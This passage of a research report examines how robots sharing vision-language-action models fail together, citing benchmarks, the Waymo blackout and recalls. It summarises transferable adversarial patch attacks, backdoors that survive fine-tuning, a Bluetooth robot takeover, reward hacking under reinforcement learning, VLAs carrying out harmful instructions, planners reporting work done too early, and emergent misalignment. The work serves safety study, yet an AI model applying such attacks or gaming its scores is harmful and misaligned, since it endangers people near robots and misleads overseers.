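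Models have improved since. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5, while the original π0 scored 53.6% in Fei and colleagues' own tests. The remaining weak spots vary by model, and a moved camera is a common difficulty that affects some models much more than others. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reaches 80% overall but only 61% when the arm starts in another pose and 66% when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 96% of trials with a changed starting pose and 61% with a moved camera. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* drops to 10% with a moved camera, although its overall score is close to that of OpenVLA-OFT.

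Tests on real robots also show that policies share some failures and differ in others. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compares several policies on one type of low-cost arm. All of them got stuck repeating movements and had trouble keeping a stable grip, but they differed widely in how well they recovered. In *Spa-Bench* (2026), the type of failure depended strongly on the task. The robot didn't move in 148 of 150 failures on counting tasks, while it chose the wrong object in 74 of 79 failures on tasks such as choosing the second object in a row. The benchmark also found that policies with similar scores can fail for different reasons, and *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways.

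These results suggest that ρ is highest between robots with the same checkpoint, remains high after light fine-tuning, and falls as the models' designs and data diverge. The effect of changing the body is harder to estimate. A humanoid's camera sits at a different height from a table-top arm's, and its arms start in a different pose. Changing the body may therefore amount to making several of the LIBERO-Plus changes at once. When Fei and colleagues combined two changes, OpenVLA-OFT generally did worse than expected from their separate effects. One body could therefore fail in scenes that another handles well, which would lower the correlation between them without making the first more reliable.

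### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers have much better measurements for language models, from which VLA backbones descend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
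|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace questions, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes (lower p) but more similar ones (higher ρ).

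In one pair directly relevant to robots, a Llama model that accepts images and a related Llama model that accepts only text gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the image model being built on the text-only one. Training a language model to process images evidently left most of its wrong answers unchanged, at least on written questions. It is unknown whether the errors also survive robot training, and some factual errors may never affect a robot's movements.

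Kim and colleagues' agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together and is not the ρ in the fleet formula. A robot can also go wrong in far more ways than a model answering a question with four options. If two arms miss a cup, one to the left and the other to the right, it is not obvious whether that should count as the same error.

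Kim and colleagues had some language models mark the answers of others. A model acting as judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company. A planner built from the same model as its VLA, as in *Gemini Robotics*, could likewise accept the VLA's mistakes when checking its work. If both misidentify a china mug as a paper cup, the planner will record a success when the VLA puts the mug in the bin.

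### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. The usual worry is that the decision-makers will fail together in unusual conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that a shared algorithm can do harm even if conditions stay normal.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that hire from the same group of candidates in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If the firms judge independently, the second brings new information about the remaining candidates and may spot a good one whom the first underrated. If both use the algorithm, the second firm works from the same ranking, including its mistakes. Each firm can still do better for itself by using the algorithm,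 so both adopt it, and the people they hire can be worse overall than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

The argument requires the firms to compete for the same candidates and their own judgements to be at least partly independent. Two kitchen robots don't compete for one cup, so most of the paradox doesn't apply to them. It is more relevant when one robot is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose one arm in a recycling plant removes bottles from a conveyor belt and a second arm, further along, picks up the ones left behind. If both run the same model, the second arm will tend to miss the same bottles. A less accurate arm that tends to miss different bottles might recover more of them.

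Later papers find that the danger in hiring is smaller than the original argument suggests. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms do much better if they take their competitors into account instead of just following the ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one type of market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

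*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that comparisons between independent firms and a shared algorithm often give the firms several separate estimates of each candidate and the algorithm only one, so the firms start with more information. The paper adds a case in which all firms use a single ranking based on the average of their separate estimates, which contains everyone's information. The objection matters most for robots. A VLA trained on recordings from many robots resembles this added case more than it resembles one firm's algorithm imposed on everyone. But the VLA also learns what the recordings have in common, including any gaps they all share.

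### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The nearest large-scale precedent comes from driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

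The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. It sometimes also sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

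Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some in ordinary congestion rather than at dark traffic lights. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must be the number of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

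Hundreds of cars with the same rule faced the same event and asked one group of people for advice at once. Pausing to ask is sensible for a single car, and no car had to misread a traffic light for the problem to occur. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, some stalled robotaxis made matters worse by blocking others, and remote helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as a separate case.

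The correlation in the fleet formula came from the rule, the power cut and the remote staff, which all the cars shared. Waymo's remedies deal with all three. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests to remote staff. An alarm also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said regulators should also require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

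The Waymo precedent is imperfect because the cars had much the same sensors, size and controls, and were all in one city during the same power cut. It shows how strongly failures can coincide within a fleet, but not whether a fault would pass from a car to a humanoid. Robots of different types in different buildings would less often meet the same trigger at the same time, but they could still depend on one planner or cloud service and might then all wait for it at once.

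### Whether one correction reaches every robot

One corrected checkpoint can replace the faulty one on every robot that runs it, and rare errors also show up sooner in a large fleet. If a scene that triggers an error occurs on average once in 10,000 days of a robot's work, a single robot would encounter it about every 27 years, and a fleet of 1,000 about every ten days. With unrelated models, each developer would have to find and correct its own errors.

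A second problem at Waymo shows how well this works under favourable conditions, because one decision changed within a day what thousands of cars could do. In the spring of 2026, some of Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Seven cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day, according to *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, puts the total at 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

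Correcting the software took longer. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, and the recall notice from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, described the remedy as still under development. The cars were evidently back on freeways by the autumn. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported. Sending a freeway ban to every car is much easier than teaching the software to recognise every kind of construction zone, and sharing a model doesn't make that teaching easier.

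Waymo also has advantages that most robot developers lack. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that Waymo owns its fleet, so it doesn't rely on other owners to install the update. The recall covered only the fifth generation of its driving software, and Waymo knew which cars ran it. NVIDIA can't make a similar list of the robots that run models derived from GR00T.

Robots that run offline get a correction only when someone installs it. Google DeepMind's on-device VLA, for example, can work without a network connection. If a tenth of the robots still running a faulty version received the new one each week, about 35% would still have the fault after ten weeks. Meanwhile, the developer can't switch those robots off remotely, the way Waymo could keep its cars off freeways, and may not learn that they have failed.

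Fine-tuned copies are even harder to correct. Replacing a copy's weights with the corrected base model would erase what the robot had learned about its own job. The owner has to fine-tune the corrected model again, which requires the original recordings, and then repeat the tests. An owner who has lost the recordings, or whose supplier has closed, may prefer to keep a robot that mostly works. Hosting makes retraining easier, because after correcting the base model, Physical Intelligence could rebuild its API customers' models from the recordings they have uploaded. A company that downloaded π0 and adapted it privately would have to do that work itself.

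Some errors also persist after retraining on new data. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%. A developer who sent that model to every robot would have fixed most of the camera problem but little of the starting-pose problem. The new weights can also introduce errors, which would reach every robot just as quickly unless the developer releases the weights in stages.

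## Attacks and hidden triggers that work on more than one model

An accidental error stays hidden until a robot encounters the scene that triggers it, such as a white mug beside a bin. An attacker can search for such a scene, and shared models make the search easier. The search is easiest with access to the network's weights, because the attacker can then calculate how each pixel of a camera image affects the output. The owner of a warehouse robot may keep its weights secret, but if the developer fine-tuned a public model such as OpenVLA or π0, an attacker can use the public model to find a scene and then try it on the private one.

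Several robots fail together by accident only if they happen to meet the same trigger at once, but an attacker can choose the day, the building and the robots to target.

### Patches made with OpenVLA

An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a network fail when the pattern appears in the camera's view. An attacker doesn't need access to the robot's software, but must put the patch where each robot's camera will capture it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tested whether a patch made with one VLA also works on others. They made their patches using only OpenVLA, without the weights or training data of the other models they tested. A single pattern had to work on every task. It covered about 5% of the image and was positioned so that it didn't hide the objects in the scene.

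The team ran its main tests in the LIBERO simulator, with 400 attempts behind each average. One patch came from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on simulated LIBERO tasks. The other came from a version trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-world recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Target model | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|
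| OpenVLA-OFT, one checkpoint for all four groups of tasks | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate checkpoint for each group | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT is fine-tuned from OpenVLA, so the first two rows show how an attack on a base model affects models derived from it. The single checkpoint became almost useless, although the attackers had never used its weights. The separately fine-tuned checkpoints held up better on average, but very unevenly. With the patch from simulated data, success was 66% on tasks that depend on spatial relations and 3% on long tasks. The long-task checkpoint was easy to disrupt, since four of the six older patches tested for comparison also cut its success to 3% or 4%.

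Patch size also made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues tested the real-world patch on the separately fine-tuned checkpoints, task success was about 80% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 21% with one covering 10%.

π0 comes from another developer and has a different backbone, and the patches barely affected it. Its success rate fell by 6 to 8.5 percentage points. A square of random noise cost OpenVLA itself about 5 points in the same paper, so much of π0's loss could come from having any unfamiliar square in the picture. On these results alone, a buyer might conclude that robots with unrelated models are fairly safe from each other's attacks.

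### Why a patch carries over

Lu and colleagues explain the spread by comparing the models' visual features, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image. If z is the public model's list for an image and g is the target model's list for the same image, they assume that

g = zA + e

where A is a fixed table of weights and e is whatever the table fails to predict. This is a linear map, in which each number in g is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in z. In their measurements, one such map accounted for about 65% of the variance in the second model's features. A patch that changes z should therefore change g as well, by at least

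‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here ‖Δz‖ and ‖Δg‖ are the sizes of the two changes. σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and ε is the most that adding the patch can change the unpredicted part. If σ_min(A) is 0.5, ε is 1, and the patch moves the public model's features by 10, then the target's features must move by at least 4.

The inequality is correct, but it guarantees little without values for σ_min(A) and ε, which Lu and colleagues don't report. If the map loses some kinds of change altogether, σ_min(A) is zero and the target's features might not change. Even a large change in features may not make the robot miss the cup.

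The 65% figure supports the general idea that the models encode images in similar ways. The evidence would be stronger if the fit were close for OpenVLA-OFT, which the patch disabled, and poor for π0, which it hardly affected. But the paper gives only one figure and doesn't name the pair of models, so it can't show whether feature similarity predicts how well a patch transfers.

### Patches that work on unrelated models

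Later work makes π0 look much less safe. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a patch with FastWAM, a world action model. Models of this type draw on predictions of how the scene will change when they generate movements. The team placed the patch on the table beneath an object that the robot had to handle, as a square with sides of 25 centimetres. It then tested the same patch on four other models, again in LIBERO, and compared it with a random pattern of the same size. The figures are success rates in per cent:

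| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Patch made with FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 35.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 41.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 49.3 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 |

π0 ended with a lower success rate than FastWAM, the model used to make the patch. The random pattern alone cost π0 about 17 points, but the designed patch cost it another 52. Liu and colleagues also remade Lu and colleagues' type of patch, this time with FastWAM and in their own positions, and π0's success rate fell to 49%. The small effect in the earlier study must therefore have depended partly on the starting model, or on the patch's size and position. It did not show that π0 was immune.

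Differences in developer and backbone thus protect models less than the first study suggested. This may be because all five models probably learned LIBERO from the same demonstrations. Tests on models that learned their tasks from different demonstrations would show whether the shared data is the cause.

Patches don't work equally well on every model. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a patch with one OpenVLA checkpoint and tested it on 12 checkpoints from three families. The average failure rate rose from 26% to nearly 100% for the four OpenVLA checkpoints, from 5% to 74% for the UniVLA family, and only from 8% to 21% for CronusVLA. Results also varied within UniVLA, where one checkpoint failed every time and another only a quarter of the time. Knowing a model's family therefore gives its owner some idea of the risk, but isn't a substitute for testing the particular checkpoint.

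The attacker can also partly control what goes wrong. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved their patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. With the patch there, the robot handled the first object correctly in 253 of 290 failed attempts. A kitchen robot might put away the cup as usual and fail only with the plate, and its owner could easily mistake this for an ordinary fault.

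Sharing can also help defenders. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a patch attack on both of a robot's cameras reduced success to 22% on one group of LIBERO tasks and 10% on another. The researchers had trained a policy for a third group to resist the attack. When they applied the resulting weight changes to the policies for the first two groups, success under attack rose to 87% and 69%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) presents another defence, against patches that interfere with how a model perceives the robot itself, but acknowledges that this defence cannot stop every attack.

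### Whether a patch works on another body

LIBERO simulates only one type of arm, the Franka, so these figures measure how well an attack transfers between models, not between robot bodies. In the columns that Lu and colleagues label "physical", the patch was made using real-world data, but the robot under attack is still a simulated Franka.

The team tested its patch on a real robot in three tasks, repeated three times, and the robot failed every time. This shows that a patch can work outside a simulator, but the paper doesn't identify the robot, and so few attempts can't establish a failure rate. Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies of their patches disrupted a real robot, but neither test compared two robot bodies.

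Two patches made from real images of one arm also worked on models controlling a different arm in simulation, which is some indirect evidence that attacks can transfer between robots. Lu and colleagues made their real-world patch with images of the WidowX, the arm in BridgeData V2, and it more than halved the success rate of a model controlling a simulated Franka. Fu and colleagues also made a patch from BridgeData V2, and the 12 checkpoints they tested in simulation failed in 64% of attempts on average. However, both arms are fixed to a table and have two-fingered grippers, and each target model controlled only the Franka.

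The two teams' explanations suggest different outcomes for a mixed fleet. Fu and colleagues argue that a VLA has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, and that a patch works across models because they mistake it for that arm. Their patches do look like metal joints and grippers. If they are right, a patch that resembles a gripper might have less effect on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Lu and colleagues see such a resemblance as a sign that a patch is too closely tied to one robot, and designed theirs to disturb more general features. Such a patch would be more likely to affect both an arm and a humanoid that share a backbone.

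The patch's position also affects how well the attack works. π0 succeeded in 24% of attempts when Liu and colleagues put their patch beneath an object, but in 50% to 77% when they put it in three fixed places on the table. A humanoid looking down at the same table would see the patch at a different size and angle, and its hands might cover it. Even a patch that exploits a weakness in the shared backbone could therefore stop one robot but not another.

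### Triggers planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until the trigger appears, for example a blue mug on the table, then fails or does what the attacker intended. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. BadVLA, a method published in 2025, planted such triggers in VLAs.

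If a backdoor in a base model survives fine-tuning, every model that customers build from that base could contain the same trigger, including models for different jobs. If fine-tuning erases the backdoor, it endangers only the robots that run the base model unchanged.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted triggers in base models with a method they call INFUSE. They then fine-tuned the models on clean recordings, as an unsuspecting customer would. They scored each attack as

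attack success = (1 − P_trigger / N_trigger) × (P_clean / N_clean)

where P is the poisoned model's success rate, N is that of a normal model, and the subscripts indicate whether the trigger is in the scene. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the poisoned OpenVLA succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The normal model's figures were 96.2% and 96.9%. The score is therefore (1 − 0.021) × 0.987, or about 97%. A high score means that the robot nearly always fails when the trigger is present and otherwise works as expected. These are the average scores after fine-tuning:

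| Model and test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated Franka | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated Franka | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated WidowX | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The BadVLA figures come from work on a competing attack. According to Zhou, Wei and colleagues, BadVLA assumes that the attacker can influence the customer's fine-tuning, so a test without that influence puts it at a disadvantage. Even so, the results show that whether a trigger survives fine-tuning depends on how the attacker planted it, so a customer can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

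On the real arm, the normal model completed only 29% of its tasks, so the score of 79.8% reflects a fall in task success from 28% without the trigger to about 5% with it. In one task, the arm had to knock over the leftmost of several water bottles. It succeeded when the blue mug was absent and consistently failed when the mug was there.

INFUSE's triggers survive fine-tuning because it changes some parts of a model far more than others. In OpenVLA-OFT, the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the joint positions and output the movements. This suits customers, who mostly need to teach the model new movements, not how to recognise a mug. But it also means that any association the base model has with a particular object can remain in every model fine-tuned from it. An accidental error in the same parts would probably survive too.

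The SpatialVLA test comes closest to showing that a trigger can carry over from one robot body to another. Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the trigger using recordings of the Franka arm in LIBERO, fine-tuned the model on recordings of a WidowX arm, and tested it on a simulated WidowX. The model put an aubergine in a basket in 96% of attempts without the trigger and in none with it. The other three tasks are less informative because even the normal model succeeded less than 30% of the time. The researchers claim only that the trigger carried over to another dataset, but the arm also changed.

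The attack only had to make the WidowX miss the basket, which many different movements would do. An attack would be less likely to make a second robot carry out one particular harmful movement, such as swinging its arm at a person standing to its left, because that movement would have to carry over along with the trigger.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested three defences on OpenVLA, where the attack scored 95.3% without any defence:

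| Defence | Attack score at the strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression of the camera images | 87.5% |
| Random noise added to the images | 91.5% |
| Resetting a fifth of the model's modules | 90.4% |

Compression and noise can blur a finely detailed pattern, but they leave an object such as a blue mug recognisable. Checking a robot's behaviour may work better, though not dependably. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report that a check for unusual movement patterns flagged every backdoor they tested on a small VLA, but that their own backdoors evaded it on OpenVLA.

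All of these backdoors are laboratory demonstrations. To plant one in a real base model, an attacker would need to alter the weights before customers download them, for instance by working for the developer or distributing a doctored copy. A patch is easier to deploy because it works on a model nobody has tampered with. However, an attacker has to make, print and place the patch, while a backdoor's trigger could be an object already found in thousands of kitchens.

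Robots of different shapes can also share a weakness unrelated to VLAs. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in two four-legged robots and two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree, which share common firmware according to releasealert.dev's vulnerability listing. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the flaw gives an attacker complete control and that an infected robot could pass the attack to others within Bluetooth range. No adversarial patch or backdoor in these studies can spread from robot to robot this way.

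## Whether a shared model gives every robot the same goals

A robot with a planted backdoor serves the attacker's purpose when the trigger appears. Robots that share a model could also share a purpose that nobody planted, if ordinary training had put it in the weights. "Goal" can mean an instruction, a tendency or an objective, and these spread between robots in different ways.

An instruction is what someone asks the robot to do now, such as "put the cup in the bin". The VLA receives it as input, and the next instruction replaces it.

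A tendency is what a robot does when the instruction is vague or unusual. If the instruction is "tidy up", one model may put every cup in the bin and another may stack them by the sink. The instruction doesn't specify either action, so the choice comes from the weights, and other robots with the same weights are likely to make the same choice.

An objective is a result that the system works towards across many situations, whether or not anyone has asked for it. Unlike a tendency, it leads the system to try other means when something gets in the way. If the bin has been moved, a robot that only tends to carry cups to it may drop a cup where the bin used to stand, while a robot with the objective of an empty counter would look for the bin or put the cup in a drawer.

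| | In the VLA | In the planner | Travels with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Arrives as input with each step | Arrives as the user's request | No |
| Tendency | Comes from the robot recordings and the backbone | Comes from the training of a general language model | Yes, unless fine-tuning removes it |
| Objective | No good evidence of one so far | Possible in principle | Yes, if training put it there |

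An operator can also write an objective into a planner's standing prompt, such as keeping a shop floor clear at all times. Every robot under that planner would work towards that objective, but the operator could remove it by deleting a sentence. An objective in the weights would be much harder to find and remove.

### Habits from imitation

Imitation training teaches a network to reproduce the movements that operators made, given a scene and an instruction. If operators always did the same thing in a certain scene, the network can learn to do it there regardless of the instruction.

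Ai and colleagues tested this in π0.7 with two tasks. When their operators cleared a table, they put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for washing up. The first task was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Operators had also recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the other way. The second task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge. Physical Intelligence's earlier models struggled with both tasks because they tended to repeat what they had learned. π0.7 did much better, although in the microwave task it depended on generated images of the goal.

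The earlier models behaved as if their goal was to save the dishes. A simpler explanation is that they had learned a sequence of movements that usually went with that scene. π0.7 threw the dishes away when told to, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of protecting them. Better instruction-following therefore weakens shared habits, but only where the instruction is clear. If a thousand robots running π0.7 are told to "tidy up", the operators' habits will still determine most of what the robots do.

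The arms that reached for a missing bottle in the LIBERO tests also seem to have followed a habit, since a system trying to put a bottle in a basket would have had a reason to look for the bottle.

The shirt-folding experiment is better evidence for something like a goal, because π0.7 reached the same result on a new body with a different grasp. But the most successful version also received generated pictures of the goal. Ai and colleagues found that training went significantly faster with such pictures, because the task then becomes working out which movement leads from the current image to the next. Much of the goal was therefore supplied as an input, like an instruction. The network that generates the pictures has its own tendencies, such as drawing a tidy table in a particular way, and all robots that use it would share them.

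### Reinforcement learning in π\*0.6

Reinforcement learning brings results into training, so it could produce stronger tendencies towards certain results. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a version of the π0.6 model that also learns from its own attempts, with a method called RECAP. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on another training method, gives a compact account of how RECAP works:

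1. The robot attempts tasks with its existing policy, and the developers add these attempts to the human demonstrations.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the recordings how well an attempt will turn out.
3. The developers use it to calculate each movement's advantage, which is how much better things went than predicted.
4. They reduce the advantage to a yes-or-no label and train the VLA to produce movements given the label, much as it does given an instruction.

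Suppose the score counts the seconds until the cup is in the bin, and the value function predicts eight more seconds. One second later, after a clean grasp, it predicts five. The expected total has fallen from eight seconds to six, so the movement has an advantage of two and gets the label "yes". If the gripper fumbles instead and the new prediction is nine, the expected total rises to ten and the label is "no". When the robot works, the software prompts the model for "yes" movements.

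What the robot learns thus depends on the score. If the person scoring the attempts looks only at the counter, pushing a cup behind the kettle counts as a success, and the robot may come to do it often. This unintended tendency would still not be an objective, because the method trains the VLA on movements that scored well and doesn't require it to search for new ways to raise the score.

Such a tendency can spread without anyone copying the weights. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7, a general model, partly on recordings that π\*0.6 had made during its reinforcement learning. π0.7 matched the specialised π\*0.6 models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at the laundry and the boxes. A version trained without any recordings of robots working by themselves did worse on all these tasks. A trick that fooled the scorer could presumably pass to the general model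 through the recordings, as the specialists' skills did, although the labels for quality and mistakes might help contain it.

### Concepts inside VLAs

Looking inside the network is another way to ask whether it contains anything like a goal. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined the feed-forward layers, parts of a transformer that process each vector separately. The output of such a layer is

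FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *wᵢ*

where *x* is the input, each *wᵢ* is a vector fixed by training, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is a number that sets how strongly the input activates that vector. Because the vectors have the same format as the network's final output, the researchers could calculate which words each one makes more likely. A vector that favours "slow", "slowly" and "gradual" probably has something to do with slowness.

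Researchers sampled ten vectors from every layer of π0 and of the original PaliGemma, and found recognisable patterns about as often in both. After robot training, fewer than a quarter of the vectors were devoted to movement, and many of the others still represented clear concepts from language. Fine-tuning a related model, π0-FAST, for one robot setup mainly changed the vectors' links to movement. A customer's fine-tuned copy may therefore keep most of the base model's concepts.

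Häon and colleagues then showed that some of these concepts affect what a robot does. They picked 10 or 20 vectors associated with "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA performed ten long tasks in simulation. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors activated than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from almost none to very large depending on the settings. They also report steering a real UR5 arm this way, after fine-tuning π0-FAST on small sets of recordings from that arm.

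A network can have a concept of speed without aiming to be fast. The experiments show that people can find and adjust some of the internal concepts that affect a robot's behavior. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could recover grounding (the link between words and things in the scene) more than 99% of the time. The paper places the failures later, where the network turns information into movement. A concept that researchers can read in a VLA may therefore have little influence on the robot, and neither study set out to find a goal.

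### Whether refusals survive robot training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a robot built from such a model might inherit this tendency. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on five tasks in a simulated kitchen. They kept each task the same but added a harmful reason for doing it. For example, the task of putting cream cheese in a bowl was given the reason of making a dog sick. The reason implied the harm, stated it as a fact, or announced it bluntly. For comparison, they wrote harmless reasons of similar length.

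π0.5 completed the task in 97% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95% to 97% with a harmful one, however blunt. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to refuse everything, since it failed in all 560 runs that included a reason. But it failed just as completely when the reason was harmless. It had been fine-tuned on one fixed sentence per task and could not cope with a longer one.

These VLAs output only movements, so they cannot verbally refuse a harmful instruction. Their activations might still distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, in which case another program could read the activations and stop the arm. Karne and Balaji trained probes to make this distinction. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a harmful instruction above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were close to 1 in the language and vision-language models from which the VLAs were built. Robot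 training lowered the score by 0.27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 for π0.5 when the harm was only implied, and by 0.14 and 0.03 when it was explicit.

Some of the high scores before robot training may come from telltale words, because a classifier that only counted words did almost as well. The information may also survive in a form that simple probes miss. Both VLAs had been adapted to this simulated kitchen, so general robot training may do less damage than these results suggest. π0.5 did the task regardless of the reason, which is clearer evidence than any of the probe results.

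Even before robot training, a model can refuse harmful requests less often when the form of its answer changes. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about a picture with harmful requests to locate something in it. On one test set, the model refused 78% of the questions but only about 10% of the location requests. Further training raised the refusal rate for location requests to 96.5%. A VLA could perhaps also learn to refuse if developers gave it an output that means "stop" and examples of when to use it. Unless they do, all the robots that share a VLA will tend to carry out any instruction the model can follow.

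### What a planner inherits

A planner has more of the abilities it would need to pursue an objective, because it follows a task over many steps and can retry the ones that fail. Google DeepMind says its planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and was trained on the same data plus extra data about physical tasks. The company reports that the two models comply about equally well with its rules against harmful content. This is modest evidence that a general model's dispositions carry over into the planner.

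Gemini 3.5 Flash is also used outside robotics to answer questions and write software. If it has an undesirable tendency, such as reporting a job as finished too early, robots of many shapes could acquire it from the planner even if their VLAs have nothing in common. Google has shown ER 2 directing Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, the Apollo 2 humanoid and the Franka Duo.

The planner still has a limited ability to judge its own progress. When placing video frames in one of five bands, from barely started to nearly done, it chose correctly 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. A planner that can't judge its progress reliably will pursue any aim clumsily, whether the aim came from a user or from training. Because a planner can write text, it can also refuse a request, but anyone who sends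 instructions directly to the VLA bypasses that refusal.

### Emergent misalignment

Planners are derived from language models, so findings about how those models acquire bad tendencies are relevant to robots. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

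This misalignment occurs only under certain conditions. Models did not develop it when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. It was also stronger when a question had the same format as the training examples.

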